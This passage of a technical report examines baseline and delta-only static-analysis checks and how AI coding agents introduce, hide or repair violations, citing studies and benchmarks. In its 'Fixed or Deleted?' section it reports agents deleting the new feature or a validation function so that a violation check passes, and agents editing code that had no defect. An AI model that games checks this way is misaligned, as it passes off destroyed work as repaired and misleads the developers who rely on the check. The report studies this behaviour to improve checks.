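Hydrogen builds a control-flow graph for each version, which maps which statements can run after which, and merges the two graphs. If a statement flagged in the old version appears in both versions and also has a warning in the new one, Hydrogen matches the two warnings. If the text comparison has marked the statement as changed, Hydrogen finds the nearest shared statements before and after it, and searches between them for a statement with identical text and a warning. An old violation therefore looks new if a name in the flagged line changes. It also looks new if Hydrogen's compiler can't process the code. The published algorithm doesn't compare the types of the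 two warnings, so it could mistake a new problem on an old statement for the old problem.

The researchers tested the tool on 96 pairs of small benchmark programs in C. In 57 pairs, the second version was a rewrite that kept the bug, so the tool had to match the warnings. In the other 39, the second version fixed the bug, so the tool had to leave the old warning unmatched. They also used 12 pairs of versions from real programs such as grep and make, and checked a sample of the results by hand.

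| Test | Cases | SCALe (text) | GumTree (syntax tree) | Hydrogen (control flow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: bug still present | 57 | 54 | 56 | 56 |
| Benchmark: bug fixed | 39 | 8 | 33 | 39 |
| Real programs: same warning in both versions | 132 | 99 | 99 | 132 |
| Real programs: warning gone | 120 | 112 | 91 | 85 |

The fixed bugs in the benchmark are the closest published test of the swap in `orders.js`. SCALe failed on 31 of the 39 because it matched the warning for the fixed bug to something else in the new version. A delta-only check built on that comparison could treat an unrelated new violation as an old one. The ranking reverses on the real programs, where SCALe was best at detecting that a warning had gone and Hydrogen was worst. SCALe's 112 is a little doubtful, since it includes 24 successes out of 21 cases for one program. Even so, Hydrogen's perfect score on the small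 benchmark didn't carry over to real code, partly because it handled multi-line statements poorly.

### When an agent rewrites the file

Both of these studies looked at changes that people made. The nearest evidence for AI-written changes comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which had to match warnings to study about 300,000 commits by AI coding assistants. It treated two warnings as the same if they had the same rule and message and were on the same or a nearby line. An unmatched warning counted as new only if it was on a line that the commit had changed, which prevents many false alarms from code that merely moved.

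They then tracked each new issue to the latest version of its repository, using the rule and a little of the surrounding code. Two of the researchers checked 99 cases by hand and found that the tracking was right in 84.8% of them, but that it recognised only 81.2% of the issues that were still there. The check did not cover the first step, in which the researchers decided what was new. This tracking is harder than comparing two neighbouring versions, because months of other edits may have been made since the issue appeared. A team that compares its code with a year-old baseline has much the same difficulty.

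How much agents disturb the matching depends on how much old code they change. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models. On a benchmark of problems in Python projects, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had. Most of the excess was in tests and documentation, and outside test files the ratio was only 1.09. On a second benchmark, of longer tasks that add features, most of the extra edits were to code. The study left out failed attempts and used a single agent program, GitHub's Copilot CLI, with different models. Its results don't suggest that agents routinely rewrite whole files to fix a bug, but neither benchmark consists of the large clean-up jobs that teams may want to give an agent on legacy code.

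Agents may still overwrite a file when a small edit would do. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) includes guidance telling them to patch the relevant lines instead of reconstructing the whole module. But matching depends on the size of the final difference. If an agent rewrites an entire file but changes only two lines, a tool that compares the two versions will find only those two lines changed.

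Mirtes's reply to the ESLint reviewer is therefore still reasonable for small changes by agents, but it is weaker when an agent replaces much of a file. In Li and Yang's sample, 1,278 warnings had truly disappeared, but developers had fixed the problem in only 138 of those cases. The other 1,140 disappeared for other reasons, such as the deletion of the code. An agent that rewrites `orders.js` deletes all three old calls, and under a count baseline it can then write three new ones anywhere in the file. It may well do so if it imitates the style of the code it is replacing.

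The agent has just written the lines containing these three violations and could easily have used the proper logger, even if the violations are arguably the old ones in new words. Mirtes wanted to spare developers interruptions over old errors they had merely moved. An agent loses much less from such an interruption, which probably strengthens the case for bradzacher's stricter matching when agents do large rewrites.

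Comparing totals also works better for some rules than for others. One stray `console.log` is about as bad as another, but two database queries that break the same security rule can carry very different risks if one uses a fixed table name and the other takes the name from a stranger's web request. Each adds one to the count, so an agent could replace the harmless query with the dangerous one without raising the total.

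Nobody seems to have measured how often such swaps happen, with human developers or with agents. A team could check its own history for changes where a rule's count stayed the same but a finer method found both a removed violation and a new one. It could also add a second CI check that reports any violation on a changed line, as softius suggests. In `orders.js`, that check would flag the call in `refundOrder`, even though the count is still three.

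## What can the check miss when an agent edits old code?

Even a tool that matches old and new violations perfectly can miss harm that a change causes. Some harmful effects never enter *V*, the set of violations the analyser finds, so a full scan would miss them too. Others enter *V* but not *N*, the set the tool reports as new, and only these are missed because the tool checks just the delta.

### A new call to an old function

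Suppose the shop's software has an old function in `files.js` that reads an invoice from disk:

```js
function readInvoice(name) {
  return fs.readFileSync("invoices/" + name, "utf8");
}
```

For years only a nightly job has called it, with names from its own list. A coding agent then adds a web page in `routes.js`:

```js
app.get("/invoice", (req, res) => {
  res.send(readInvoice(req.query.name));
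});
```

A visitor can now ask for `../config/keys.json` and receive a file from outside the invoice folder. The agent didn't change `readInvoice`, but its call turned a harmless weakness into a vulnerability.

Analysers differ in what they report. A simple rule might flag every file path that the code builds from a variable. If an old function builds a path this way, the warning is already in the baseline, and a new call to the function doesn't add another. Comparing full scans from before and after the change wouldn't help either, because both list the same warning. Whoever accepted the baseline entry did so when no outsider could reach the function, but the new call lets outsiders reach it.

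A data-flow analyser, which follows untrusted data through the program, would produce a new warning, because visitors had no path to the file read before. But it may well attach the warning to the file read itself, on a line the agent didn't change. The main tools would probably treat that warning as follows:

- CodeQL, GitHub's security analyser, would keep it. GitHub's *Using incremental analysis with the CodeQL CLI* tells teams to keep an alert if its main location or any related location overlaps a changed line. CodeQL's data-flow alerts link to the place where the untrusted data enters, which here is in the agent's new code.
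- Semgrep would miss it. According to Semgrep, its scans of pull requests consider only changes within modified files and do not support cross-file analysis.
- GitLab's Advanced SAST could miss it in diff-based mode. GitLab scans the modified files and the files that import them, but not the files that they import, and `routes.js` imports `files.js`. GitLab's reason is that imported files typically don't affect how the modified code behaves. In this example the effect runs the other way, from the modified code into the imported file.
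- SonarQube would leave it out. Sonar's *Pull request analysis*, from the company that makes SonarQube, explains that the tool does not report new issues on lines that the pull request left unchanged.

CodeQL's filter would probably also drop an alert when the agent's new line only connects an old web page to an old file read. Both ends of that path are in unchanged code, and the published rule doesn't mention the steps in between.

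### Violations in code the agent did not change

An agent can also cause a violation in a file it never opened. *Understanding new issues on old code*, a guide on Sonar's forum, gives the example of a method that could never return null and now can. Every old call that uses the result without checking it becomes a new violation. In the shop's software, an agent might make `findCustomer` return null for closed accounts. The untouched file `receipts.js` would then crash whenever it looked up a closed account, because it reads `findCustomer(id).email` without checking for null.

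With a stored baseline, a tool that analyses the whole repository reports the warning in `receipts.js` because it matches no baseline entry. A changed-line filter and a check limited to changed files both miss the warning, because the agent did not edit `receipts.js`.

GitLab's diff-based mode would scan `receipts.js` because that file imports the one the agent changed, but it can miss vulnerabilities that span longer chains of imports. GitLab's design document gives an example in which file A imports B, B imports C, and C imports D. If the agent changes D and the tool follows the imports back two levels, it scans D, C and B but not A, so it misses a vulnerability in which untrusted data enters at C and reaches a dangerous operation in A.

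Deletions can cause the same trouble within a single file. If an agent removes the only line that uses a variable, the declaration above it now breaks the rule against unused variables, although nobody has edited it. In the forum thread *SonarQube is detecting new issues over 0 lines of new code*, a Sonar employee accepts that such an issue is legitimately new and says the company has never had a good way to reflect deletions. CodeQL's method can miss such issues too, because it counts only added and modified lines as changed. For a pull request that only deletes code, GitHub tells teams to supply a dummy entry that matches nothing, so the check can't report any alerts.

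Until March 2023, GitHub's code scanning showed every alert unique to the pull request's branch. GitHub's *Code scanning shows more accurate and relevant alerts on pull requests* (2023) announced that it would show only alerts on changed lines, which developers could fix more easily. In 2025, GitHub applied the limit to the analysis as well. According to its *Incremental security analysis makes CodeQL up to 20% faster in pull requests* (2025), the program that runs CodeQL had previously returned every alert in the codebase, and now returns only new ones in the changed code. Most users see no difference, but a team whose own scripts relied on the complete list no longer gets it. GitHub's *Triaging code scanning alerts in pull requests* links to the full set of alerts on a branch, but a reviewer or an agent has to open that page separately.

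GitLab runs a full scan on the default branch after each merge, and Semgrep suggests running one daily or weekly. Warnings from these later scans help only if somebody acts on them, and a recent change to SonarQube makes that less likely.

A SonarQube quality gate is a set of conditions that a project must meet, and many teams apply it mainly to new code. In version 2026.2, Sonar gave most new issues the date of the analysis that found them, so the warning in `receipts.js` would have counted as new after the merge and could have failed the gate. Since version 2026.5, Sonar has dated each new issue by the last commit to its line, if the project's history is available. If nobody has edited that line of `receipts.js` for years, the warning now counts as old from the day it appears. It still appears in the results for the whole codebase, but it no longer fails conditions on new code. Sonar's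 *LTA to LTA release notes* warn that some gates may change from failing to passing.

Sonar has a good reason for the change, because new rules, analyser upgrades and dependency changes can all raise issues on lines nobody has touched, and a team shouldn't have to stop work for each of them. But a line's date doesn't show whether a better analyser has just found an existing problem or a recent merge caused it.

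There don't seem to be any published figures on how many of the warnings a change causes are outside the lines it changed. User reports are hard to interpret. In the thread *SonarQube detects existing code as new code*, Christoph describes merging a two-line change that had passed its check. SonarQube then showed eight new issues, five of them in two classes the team hadn't touched. A Sonar employee asked whether the change had altered a function's return value. It hadn't, and those classes couldn't call the changed code. The discussion moved on to an error in the build log and never settled the cause. In another thread, *Sonar is reporting new issues on source files that have not been modified for months*, a user concluded that a new call to an existing function had probably triggered the warning.

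Liu and colleagues' study of AI-assisted commits left out warnings on unchanged lines, so it doesn't measure how often edits cause them. A team could measure this in its own code by analysing the whole repository before and after each of, say, 200 past merges.

### Old entries that cover new code

Some violations in the baseline can get worse without the check reporting them. Suppose the team limits functions to 50 lines, and `createOrder` has 180, so the baseline has one entry for it. An agent adds 60 lines, bringing the function to 240, but this is still one violation. The tool correctly matches it to the old entry and reports nothing. A changed-line filter also reports nothing if the analyser attaches the warning to the function's first line and the agent edited further down. A full scan still lists the function, but someone would have to compare the two lengths to notice the growth.

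Developers also complain about the opposite result. *Questions from our Development Team* describes a pull request that changed a single URL. SonarQube failed it because the surrounding method's cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, was 56 when the limit was 15. The edit hadn't affected the complexity, but the developer now seemed responsible for rewriting the method.

A tool could avoid both results by recording the measured value as well as the violation. If *L* is the limit, *b* the recorded value and *m* the value after the change, it would report the function only when

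*m* > max(*L*, *b*)

This reports the growth from 180 lines to 240 and ignores the edit to the URL.

Canva, a design software company, chose a stricter approach. It marks certain rules as "in migration" and reports their violations only in changed files, one of its developers explained in the discussion of softius's ESLint proposal. Anyone who changes such a file has to deal with its old errors too. This would catch the longer `createOrder`, but a developer who changed one URL could again face a rewrite.

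Exempting a whole file from a rule leaves much more room. RuboCop, a linter for the Ruby language, can generate a to-do file that hides all existing violations. RuboCop's *Auto-generating Configuration* explains that the file usually does this by listing the files in which each rule should not apply. An entry might look like this:

```yaml
Style/ClassVars:
  Exclude:
    - 'lib/orders.rb'
```

This rule forbids class variables. Suppose `lib/orders.rb` contained one when the team generated the list. If an agent adds five more, RuboCop reports none of them. A tool that used a count file like ESLint's would report all six.

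The exemption can also extend to new files. By default, if more than 15 files break a rule, the generated file turns that rule off for the whole project, including files an agent adds later. A team can prevent this with the option `--no-exclude-limit`. For rules about size and complexity, RuboCop instead raises the limit to the highest value already in the project. If the longest method has 180 lines, the limit becomes 180 everywhere, and an agent can add a 179-line method to a new file or lengthen a shorter method to 180 lines without a warning.

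RuboCop's `--report-unused-todo-entries` option fails the build if a file no longer breaks the rule it is exempt from. As with ESLint's count, an agent can still replace one violation with another without being caught.

A full scan also has to ignore the to-do file, but the scanner's own settings can contain similar exemptions. GitLab's analyser skips tests, third-party code and build output by default, so it won't examine code that an agent adds there, even when it scans the default branch after the merge.

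### A safeguard that no rule requires

Suppose `cancelOrder` begins with this line:

```js
if (order.customerId !== user.id) throw new Error("Not your order");
```

Suppose an agent simplifies a function that cancels orders and removes the line that checks whether the order belongs to the customer. Any customer can now cancel anyone else's order. The analyser has no rule about who may cancel an order, so it reports nothing before or after the change. A full scan would also miss the mistake, though a test or a careful reviewer might catch it. An agent that deletes an entire feature can even lower the violation count, because the feature's old violations disappear with it.

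An analyser can detect the removal of some safeguards. If `readInvoice` had a line that rejected names containing `..`, a data-flow analyser might recognise it as protection and produce a warning once an agent deleted it. A check against a stored baseline would report that warning, but CodeQL's changed-line method would not if the pull request contained only deletions. A team can also turn an unwritten safeguard into a rule, such as requiring every function that changes an order to call a permission check.

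The table compares these cases under four scopes. It assumes that matching is perfect and that the last two checks analyse the whole repository. "Changed files" means all warnings, old or new, in the files the agent edited. Only the stored baseline includes exemptions.

| The agent's edit | Changed lines | Changed files | Stored baseline | Full scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes `readInvoice` to visitors (simple rule) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Lists the old warning, unchanged |
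| Exposes `readInvoice` to visitors (data-flow analyser) | Depends on related locations | Missed | Reported | Reported |
| Lets `findCustomer` return null, which breaks `receipts.js` | Missed | Missed | Reported | Reported |
| Deletes the only use of a variable | Missed | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Makes an overlong function longer | Usually missed | Reported | Missed | Lists the old warning |
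| Adds a violation to an exempt file | Reported | Reported | Missed | Reported |
| Removes the ownership check from `cancelOrder` | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A stored baseline hides only one kind of additional violation that a full scan would report, which is a violation in new code in an exempt file. For the exposed function and the overlong one, a full scan only repeats a warning the team has already seen, without showing that the problem has become worse. Changed-line filters hide more than a baseline does, because they also drop new violations in old code.

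### How SWE-CC decides what an agent is responsible for

Researchers who grade agents also have to decide which code to grade. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-CC, a benchmark from October 2026, to test whether coding agents follow the written contribution rules of open-source projects. These rules cover much more than static analysis, and the benchmark has no baseline files, but its treatment of old code is unusually explicit.

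The researchers used an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to extract 1,759 rules from the contributor documentation of 12 repositories, including Django and SymPy. They kept the 823 that were mandatory and that a program could check, and had the model write a small checker for each. Two engineers inspected 150 of the checkers, and the researchers estimate from this sample that about 87% of all the checkers apply their rule correctly. The most common fault was applying a rule too widely.

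The 500 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. Agents had to deliver a fix, commits and a pull request description. Four models, each in two agent programs, attempted every task twice, once with links to the project's documentation and once with a local file that listed the rules. This made 8,000 runs in total.

When agents had only the addresses of the documentation, they violated 43.1% of the applicable policies, excluding those for which the checks were inconclusive. Their patches still passed the tests in about 83% of runs. The violations were partly because agents tried to fetch the documentation in only 28.9% of runs and obtained any rules from it in 12.6%. With the local file, they violated about 34%. The best combination, DeepSeek V4 Flash in the OpenHands program, complied with 63.8% of policies with only the addresses and 71.2% with the local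 file. None of the four models was among the strongest available by the end of 2026, so current agents may do better.

Compliance varied widely by type of rule. These are the averages for OpenHands:

| Type of rule | Number of policies | Followed, addresses only | Followed, local file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 163 | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Specialised changes | 107 | 72.8% | 69.3% |
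| Tests and test style | 160 | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Git and commit conventions | 40 | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Documentation | 224 | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Code and quality | 35 | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Pull request and release details | 57 | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 37 | 20.6% | 30.7% |

The 43.1% is therefore a poor guide to how often agents break the kind of rule that a linter checks. The published figures imply that, when agents had only the addresses, about two-fifths of the violations were of rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing the use of AI, and about an eighth were of rules about language and framework style. In runs that fixed the bug, half the violations were in the agent's actions, such as committing without first running the tests, which no scan of the code would reveal. The "code and quality" group includes passing a project's linters, but the checkers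 reached a verdict in only 27% of the cases where that group's policies applied.

Each checker uses one of three ownership modes to decide what the agent is responsible for:

- *Created* asks whether the agent produced something, such as a changelog entry, or applies to things it produced, such as its commit messages.
- *Touched* applies formatting rules only to the lines that the agent changed.
- *Enclosing* extends to the code around an edit. An agent that edits a function becomes responsible for keeping the function's description, and any runnable examples in it, consistent with the code. It is not responsible for prose it didn't write.

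If a rule names a linter such as flake8, the checker runs it on the changed files before and after the agent's work and scores the difference. This delta-only check uses no stored baseline. Dang and colleagues exclude existing code because a wider check would grade the work of the repository's developers, who are not under test.

### A fair grade may be too narrow a check

That exclusion is reasonable for a benchmark. Without it, an agent whose task was in a messier file could score lower than another agent that did equally good work. But a team deciding whether to merge a pull request needs to know what state the software will be in afterwards, regardless of who wrote the faulty line.

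The fairness argument justifies ignoring violations that existed before the agent started, but not the crash in `receipts.js`, which the agent caused by changing `findCustomer`. A checker that holds the agent responsible only for the lines it changed doesn't count this crash against it, so the checker is too lenient even for grading. Holding the agent responsible for what its change causes would be a better standard, but this requires analyzing the whole repository before and after the change.

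`readInvoice` is a harder case. The agent didn't write the unsafe line, and under a simple rule its edit adds no new violation. A fair grader might blame the original author for the weakness and the agent for exposing it. The team has to prevent the vulnerability in either case, and that is probably easiest while the agent is still working on the call. Hiding the old warning then saves very little attention, since the new code directly uses the function it concerns.

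Narrow grading can also reward an agent for doing less. Dang and colleagues give the example of a one-line commit that triggers six policies and passes them all, so it scores 100%, while a fuller contribution that triggers 24 and passes 23 scores 96%. They therefore report how many policies each agent triggered alongside its compliance rate. A delta-only check in CI creates a similar incentive to avoid old code. An agent could write a second, safe invoice reader next to `readInvoice` and leave the old function available for the next agent to call. The check would pass, and so would SWE-CC's formatting rules, because neither examines the unchanged function.

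## Do coding agents add violations, and do they fix the ones they are shown?

Most commits by AI coding assistants add no violations that common analysers report, but those that do tend to add many. Liu and colleagues examined 302,579 commits in 6,299 public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars each. Every commit carried an explicit sign of GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, such as a line naming the assistant as co-author. The researchers ran ESLint, the Python linter Pylint and Semgrep on the production files that each commit modified, before and after the change. They found 484,366 introduced issues in 27,677 commits (9.1% of the total), an average of 17.5 per affected commit.

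| Type of issue | Introduced | Share of all issues | Commits that introduced any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells (code that is hard to maintain) | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |

The most common smell was code that catches every kind of error, which can hide real failures. Most of the correctness issues were undefined names. In one project, Devin added a call that passed a variable, `cache`, that didn't exist, and the maintainer removed it 42 days later. The most common security issue was a file path built from a variable, the same weakness as in the invented `readInvoice`.

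Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and judged 85.9% of them real. False warnings can be much more common with other tools. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026), a study of ten projects built with Cursor, removed 33.5% of SonarQube's warnings because they matched eight recurring kinds of false alarm.

### What the count leaves out

Liu and colleagues count an issue as introduced only if it is on a line that the commit changed, so their study, like a changed-line filter, would miss the crash in `receipts.js`. The 484,366 issues they counted include only those in code the agents wrote, and nobody knows how many more the agents' changes caused elsewhere.

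The same rule makes it hard to tell whether agents clean up more than they add. The assistants' commits fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a net improvement of 7,069. For security, they introduced about 1.5 times as many issues as they fixed. But an old issue that no longer has a match counts as fixed wherever it was, while an unmatched new issue counts only if it is on a changed line. If a commit inserts 200 lines at the top of a file, an old warning below them moves too far to be matched. Under the published rule, it then counts as fixed in its old position but not as introduced in its new one. Deleting faulty code also counts as a fix. The net improvement in code smells is only 1.6% of the fixes, so this bias could easily account for it. The security result is more convincing because the bias would make the agents look better, not worse.

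### What does 22.7% survival mean?

Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still in the latest version of the repository. The rest were gone but not necessarily repaired, because an issue also counts as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the file. Most of the warnings that disappeared in Li and Yang's sample had not been repaired either.

The surviving share was about the same for issues less than three months old (21.3%) as for those more than nine months old (22.8%). If issues disappeared at a steady rate, a smaller share of the older ones would remain. People may remove issues soon after a commit or not at all, or the earlier commits may have come from different kinds of projects. The overall share of 22.7% is also in some doubt. The published accuracy figures imply that 48 of the 99 issues the researchers checked by hand were still present, about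 twice the overall share. The difference may arise because a few commits with very many issues dominate the total.

The study has no human comparison, so we can't tell from the survival figure whether agents' violations last longer than those in human-written code. Liu and colleagues left the comparison out because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so it is hard to find commits that are certainly human. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) describes an alternative in which an agent fixes issues that developers had already fixed before 2021, and the same analysers are run on both versions. This would compare the violations each adds, but not how long they survive in a real project.

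*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people across 3,858 pull requests to Python projects. The two groups were nearly equal on the usual measures of size and complexity, but agents duplicated more existing code. The researchers measured duplication in the 617 pull requests to crewAI. For each one, they took the new function that most resembled an existing function and scored the similarity. The average was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. An ordinary linter would probably miss much of this duplication, because the copies do the same job with different code. The duplication result comes from one repository, where agents may have had different tasks from the human contributors.

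The surviving issues matter to a team that starts a baseline now, whether or not human developers would have done better. If all these repositories recorded their current warnings as baselines, using the same analysers, the baselines would exempt roughly 105,000 warnings introduced in AI-assisted commits.

### Repeated work on the same code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent keeps building on its own work, which a study of single commits can't show. It gives agents 36 programming problems with a total of 196 steps, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and extends the program it wrote earlier, without seeing the previous conversation, the tests or any score for code quality.

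The researchers use two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a known wasteful pattern. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. To calculate it, they first give each function *f* a mass:

mass(*f*) = *CC*(*f*) × √*SLOC*(*f*)

*CC* is cyclomatic complexity and *SLOC* is the number of lines of source code. Erosion is the total mass of the functions with *CC* above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions.

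Suppose a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with complexity 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 0.5. If an agent then adds branches until the large function has complexity 40, still in 100 lines, erosion rises to 0.67. A linter with a complexity limit of 10 reports one violation before and after the change, so a delta-only check reports nothing new, as with the overlong `createOrder` in the previous section.

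Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. A delta-only check with a suitable limit would catch most of that increase, but it would miss much of the growth in functions already over the limit. The average complexity of a program's most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints.

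The share of code matching the wasteful patterns barely changed during the runs, so agents didn't break these pattern rules at a faster rate as they went on. Duplication, however, grew by 96%. Code quality declined mostly in structure, and line-by-line rules are bad at detecting structural problems.

Orlanski and colleagues compared these programs with 473 Python repositories on GitHub. The agents' programs averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, while the repositories averaged 0.34 and 0.19. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the repositories. The comparison is rough because each checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while the researchers sampled up to 30 commits from each repository, and many of the repositories are large and mature. The evidence that agents' code erodes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it erodes five times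 faster per step than code in the repositories.

Newer models do better on some of these measures. Snorkel AI helped fund the work, and the leaderboard in its *SlopCode Bench* includes models released after the paper. In the table below, a checkpoint counts as passed only if the program also passes the tests from earlier checkpoints.

| Model and effort setting | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
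|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high (best in the paper) | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT 6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Average of the 473 repositories | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

GPT 6 Astra at its highest setting wrote less verbose code than the average repository, but its erosion was well above the human figure. Raising the effort setting reduced erosion for both Opus 5.5 and Astra, at three to four times the cost per checkpoint. Some older leaderboard entries match the paper's runs with special quality prompts, and Snorkel AI doesn't label the prompts, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

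Those prompts improved the code's initial quality more than they slowed its decline. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With this prompt, quality still usually got worse from one checkpoint to the next, and GPT 5.4 was the only model whose code improved over a run.

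*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* compares agent-written and human-written code using pairs of consecutive pull requests. An agent carries out the second task on top of either a human's or an agent's version of the first. Agents solved the second task less often on agent-written code, by 1.0 to 13.0 percentage points depending on the model. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with the 473 repositories because the second task was the same in both conditions. The models included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the gap may be different now.

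### Cleaner and messier versions of the same project

If agents struggle with poor code, a team's grandfathered violations hinder every agent that works near them. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested this in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, using six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair have the same architecture, dependencies and outward behaviour, but one has far fewer SonarQube issues. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube.

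AI agents created the pairs of cleaner and messier codebases in both directions. For three private SonarSource projects, they made a clean codebase worse by copying logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into large ones. For three public projects, they cleaned up the code by working through SonarQube's list of issues. Tests checked that behaviour stayed the same. One of the private projects had 94 issues in its cleaner version and 2,825 in its messier one. Using both directions makes it less likely that the results come from a peculiarity of how the agents cleaned up or worsened the code.

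The researchers then wrote 33 tasks and had Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempt each one ten times on each version, for 660 trials in all. The task descriptions named no files or functions, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. Six tasks were controls in areas where the two versions were the same.

| Measure | Cleaner version compared with messier |
|---|---|
| Share of hidden tests passed | 91.3% compared with 92.1% |
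| Tokens read by the model | 7.1% fewer |
| Tokens written by the model | 8.5% fewer |
| Returns to a file the agent had already edited | 34% fewer |
| Different files read | 3.2% more |

The agent used slightly more tokens on the messier code but was no less successful. The difference came mostly from tasks that spanned several modules, where the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens on the cleaner version. In tasks centred on one very complex function or class, it read 1.8% more on the cleaner version, because the clean-up had often spread the logic over more places.

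Results varied a lot around these averages. The cleaner version needed fewer input tokens in 16 of the 27 main tasks and more in the other 11. Even among ten attempts at the same task on the same code, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. A 7% saving might add up over thousands of tasks, but it is a weak reason on its own to clear a baseline.

Trivedi and Schmitt did not run SonarQube on the code the agents wrote, so they don't know whether agents copied existing violations and added more new ones in the messier versions. Both versions could pass the hidden tests even if one gained many more violations. This question matters more for a delta-only check than the token count does, and researchers could answer it using the same pairs of repositories.

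### Repairs with and without a checker's findings

Agents can repair many violations if a tool shows them where each one is. Laura Wynter's *Fixed or Deleted?* tests this with 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Each added a small feature, and Wynter planted 31 defects across them, mostly breaches of project-specific rules. Three models each worked on every pull request five times alone and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a checker that Wynter's company, CodeAssure Labs, sells.

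Without CodeAssure, the agent had to review the pull request against the project's conventions and fix any problems. With CodeAssure, it received the location of each violation and a repair goal, but no patch. A run counts as a repair in the table only if every defect is gone, the code compiles and the new feature is still present. Each figure is out of 125 runs.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Feature deleted alone | Feature deleted with findings |
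|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 32 (26%) | 86 (69%) | 13 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 57 (46%) | 113 (90%) | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (large) | 56 (45%) | 116 (93%) | 44 | 0 |

The improvement came mainly from knowing the rules. When the code revealed the defect, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name, agents without the findings fixed 44 of 45 cases. For rules about architecture and process, they fixed only 37 of 135, compared with 121 when they had the findings. These counts don't require the code to compile. A local list of the rules helped agents much less in SWE-CC, although its tasks and rules were different.

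A general review was much less useful. With comments from GitHub Copilot's code review in its default configuration, Haiku made the repair in 32% of runs and Sonnet in 46%, not significantly more than they did alone. Nine free analysers with no project-specific rules together found only 8 of the 31 defects, so a check that used them to report only new violations would have shown the agent nothing in most of these pull requests.

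### Deleting the feature instead of fixing it

The deletions are a particular problem for delta-only checks. When Fable worked alone, it removed the new feature in 44 of 125 runs, usually by deleting the file that contained the defect. The analyser then no longer finds the violation, so a check that tests only whether the new violations are gone will pass. By that standard Fable alone succeeded in 80% of runs, but it properly repaired the code in only 45%.

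CodeAssure also reports when an agent deletes a file that the pull request added. When *Fixed or Deleted?* repeated the runs with only this check switched off, deletions rose from 7 to 19 for Haiku, from 2 to 29 for Sonnet and from 0 to 17 for Fable. Telling agents where the violations were therefore did little by itself to stop Sonnet deleting features, and Haiku deleted more than it had alone. Some agents also got past the check by removing code within a file. In two Python pull requests, they satisfied a layering rule by deleting the function that validated the data.

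Five other pull requests had no defect. Agents working alone still edited the code in 64% of runs for Haiku, 100% for Sonnet and 80% for Fable, and Fable deleted the feature in its remaining runs. With CodeAssure, which reported nothing to fix, the agents left the code unchanged in all 75 runs. But the instructions also differed. The agents working alone were told to review the change and fix any problems, which may have led them to assume there were some, while the agents with CodeAssure were told only to fix reported findings. The study can't separate the effect of CodeAssure from that of the instructions.

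An agent may also assume that a partial list of violations is complete. One planted defect broke four calls to a function, and CodeAssure reported only one of them to the agent. In four of its five runs with the checker, Haiku repaired only that call. Without the checker, it repaired all four calls in every run. Sonnet and Fable always fixed the function itself, which repaired all four calls. A report of only new violations omits old ones by design, so agents, especially weaker ones, may ignore an old violation right next to the one they are repairing.

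Wynter took some precautions against bias, such as writing the scoring rules before the runs and publishing every outcome. But the full transcripts and changes are available only under a confidentiality agreement, and the same team built the scorer and the checker. Wynter had also set up the checker with the kinds of rules that the planted defects broke. Agents that received findings could make a second attempt, which agents working alone could not. The large gains are good evidence that precise findings help, but the gains would probably be smaller in a project with incomplete rules.

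### Would an agent repair an old violation?

All the defects in *Fixed or Deleted?* were new. Agents can also repair old defects when asked to, as CodeCureAgent did with existing SonarQube warnings. It is less clear what they do when an old warning appears during other work, as with the three older `console.log` calls in `orders.js`.

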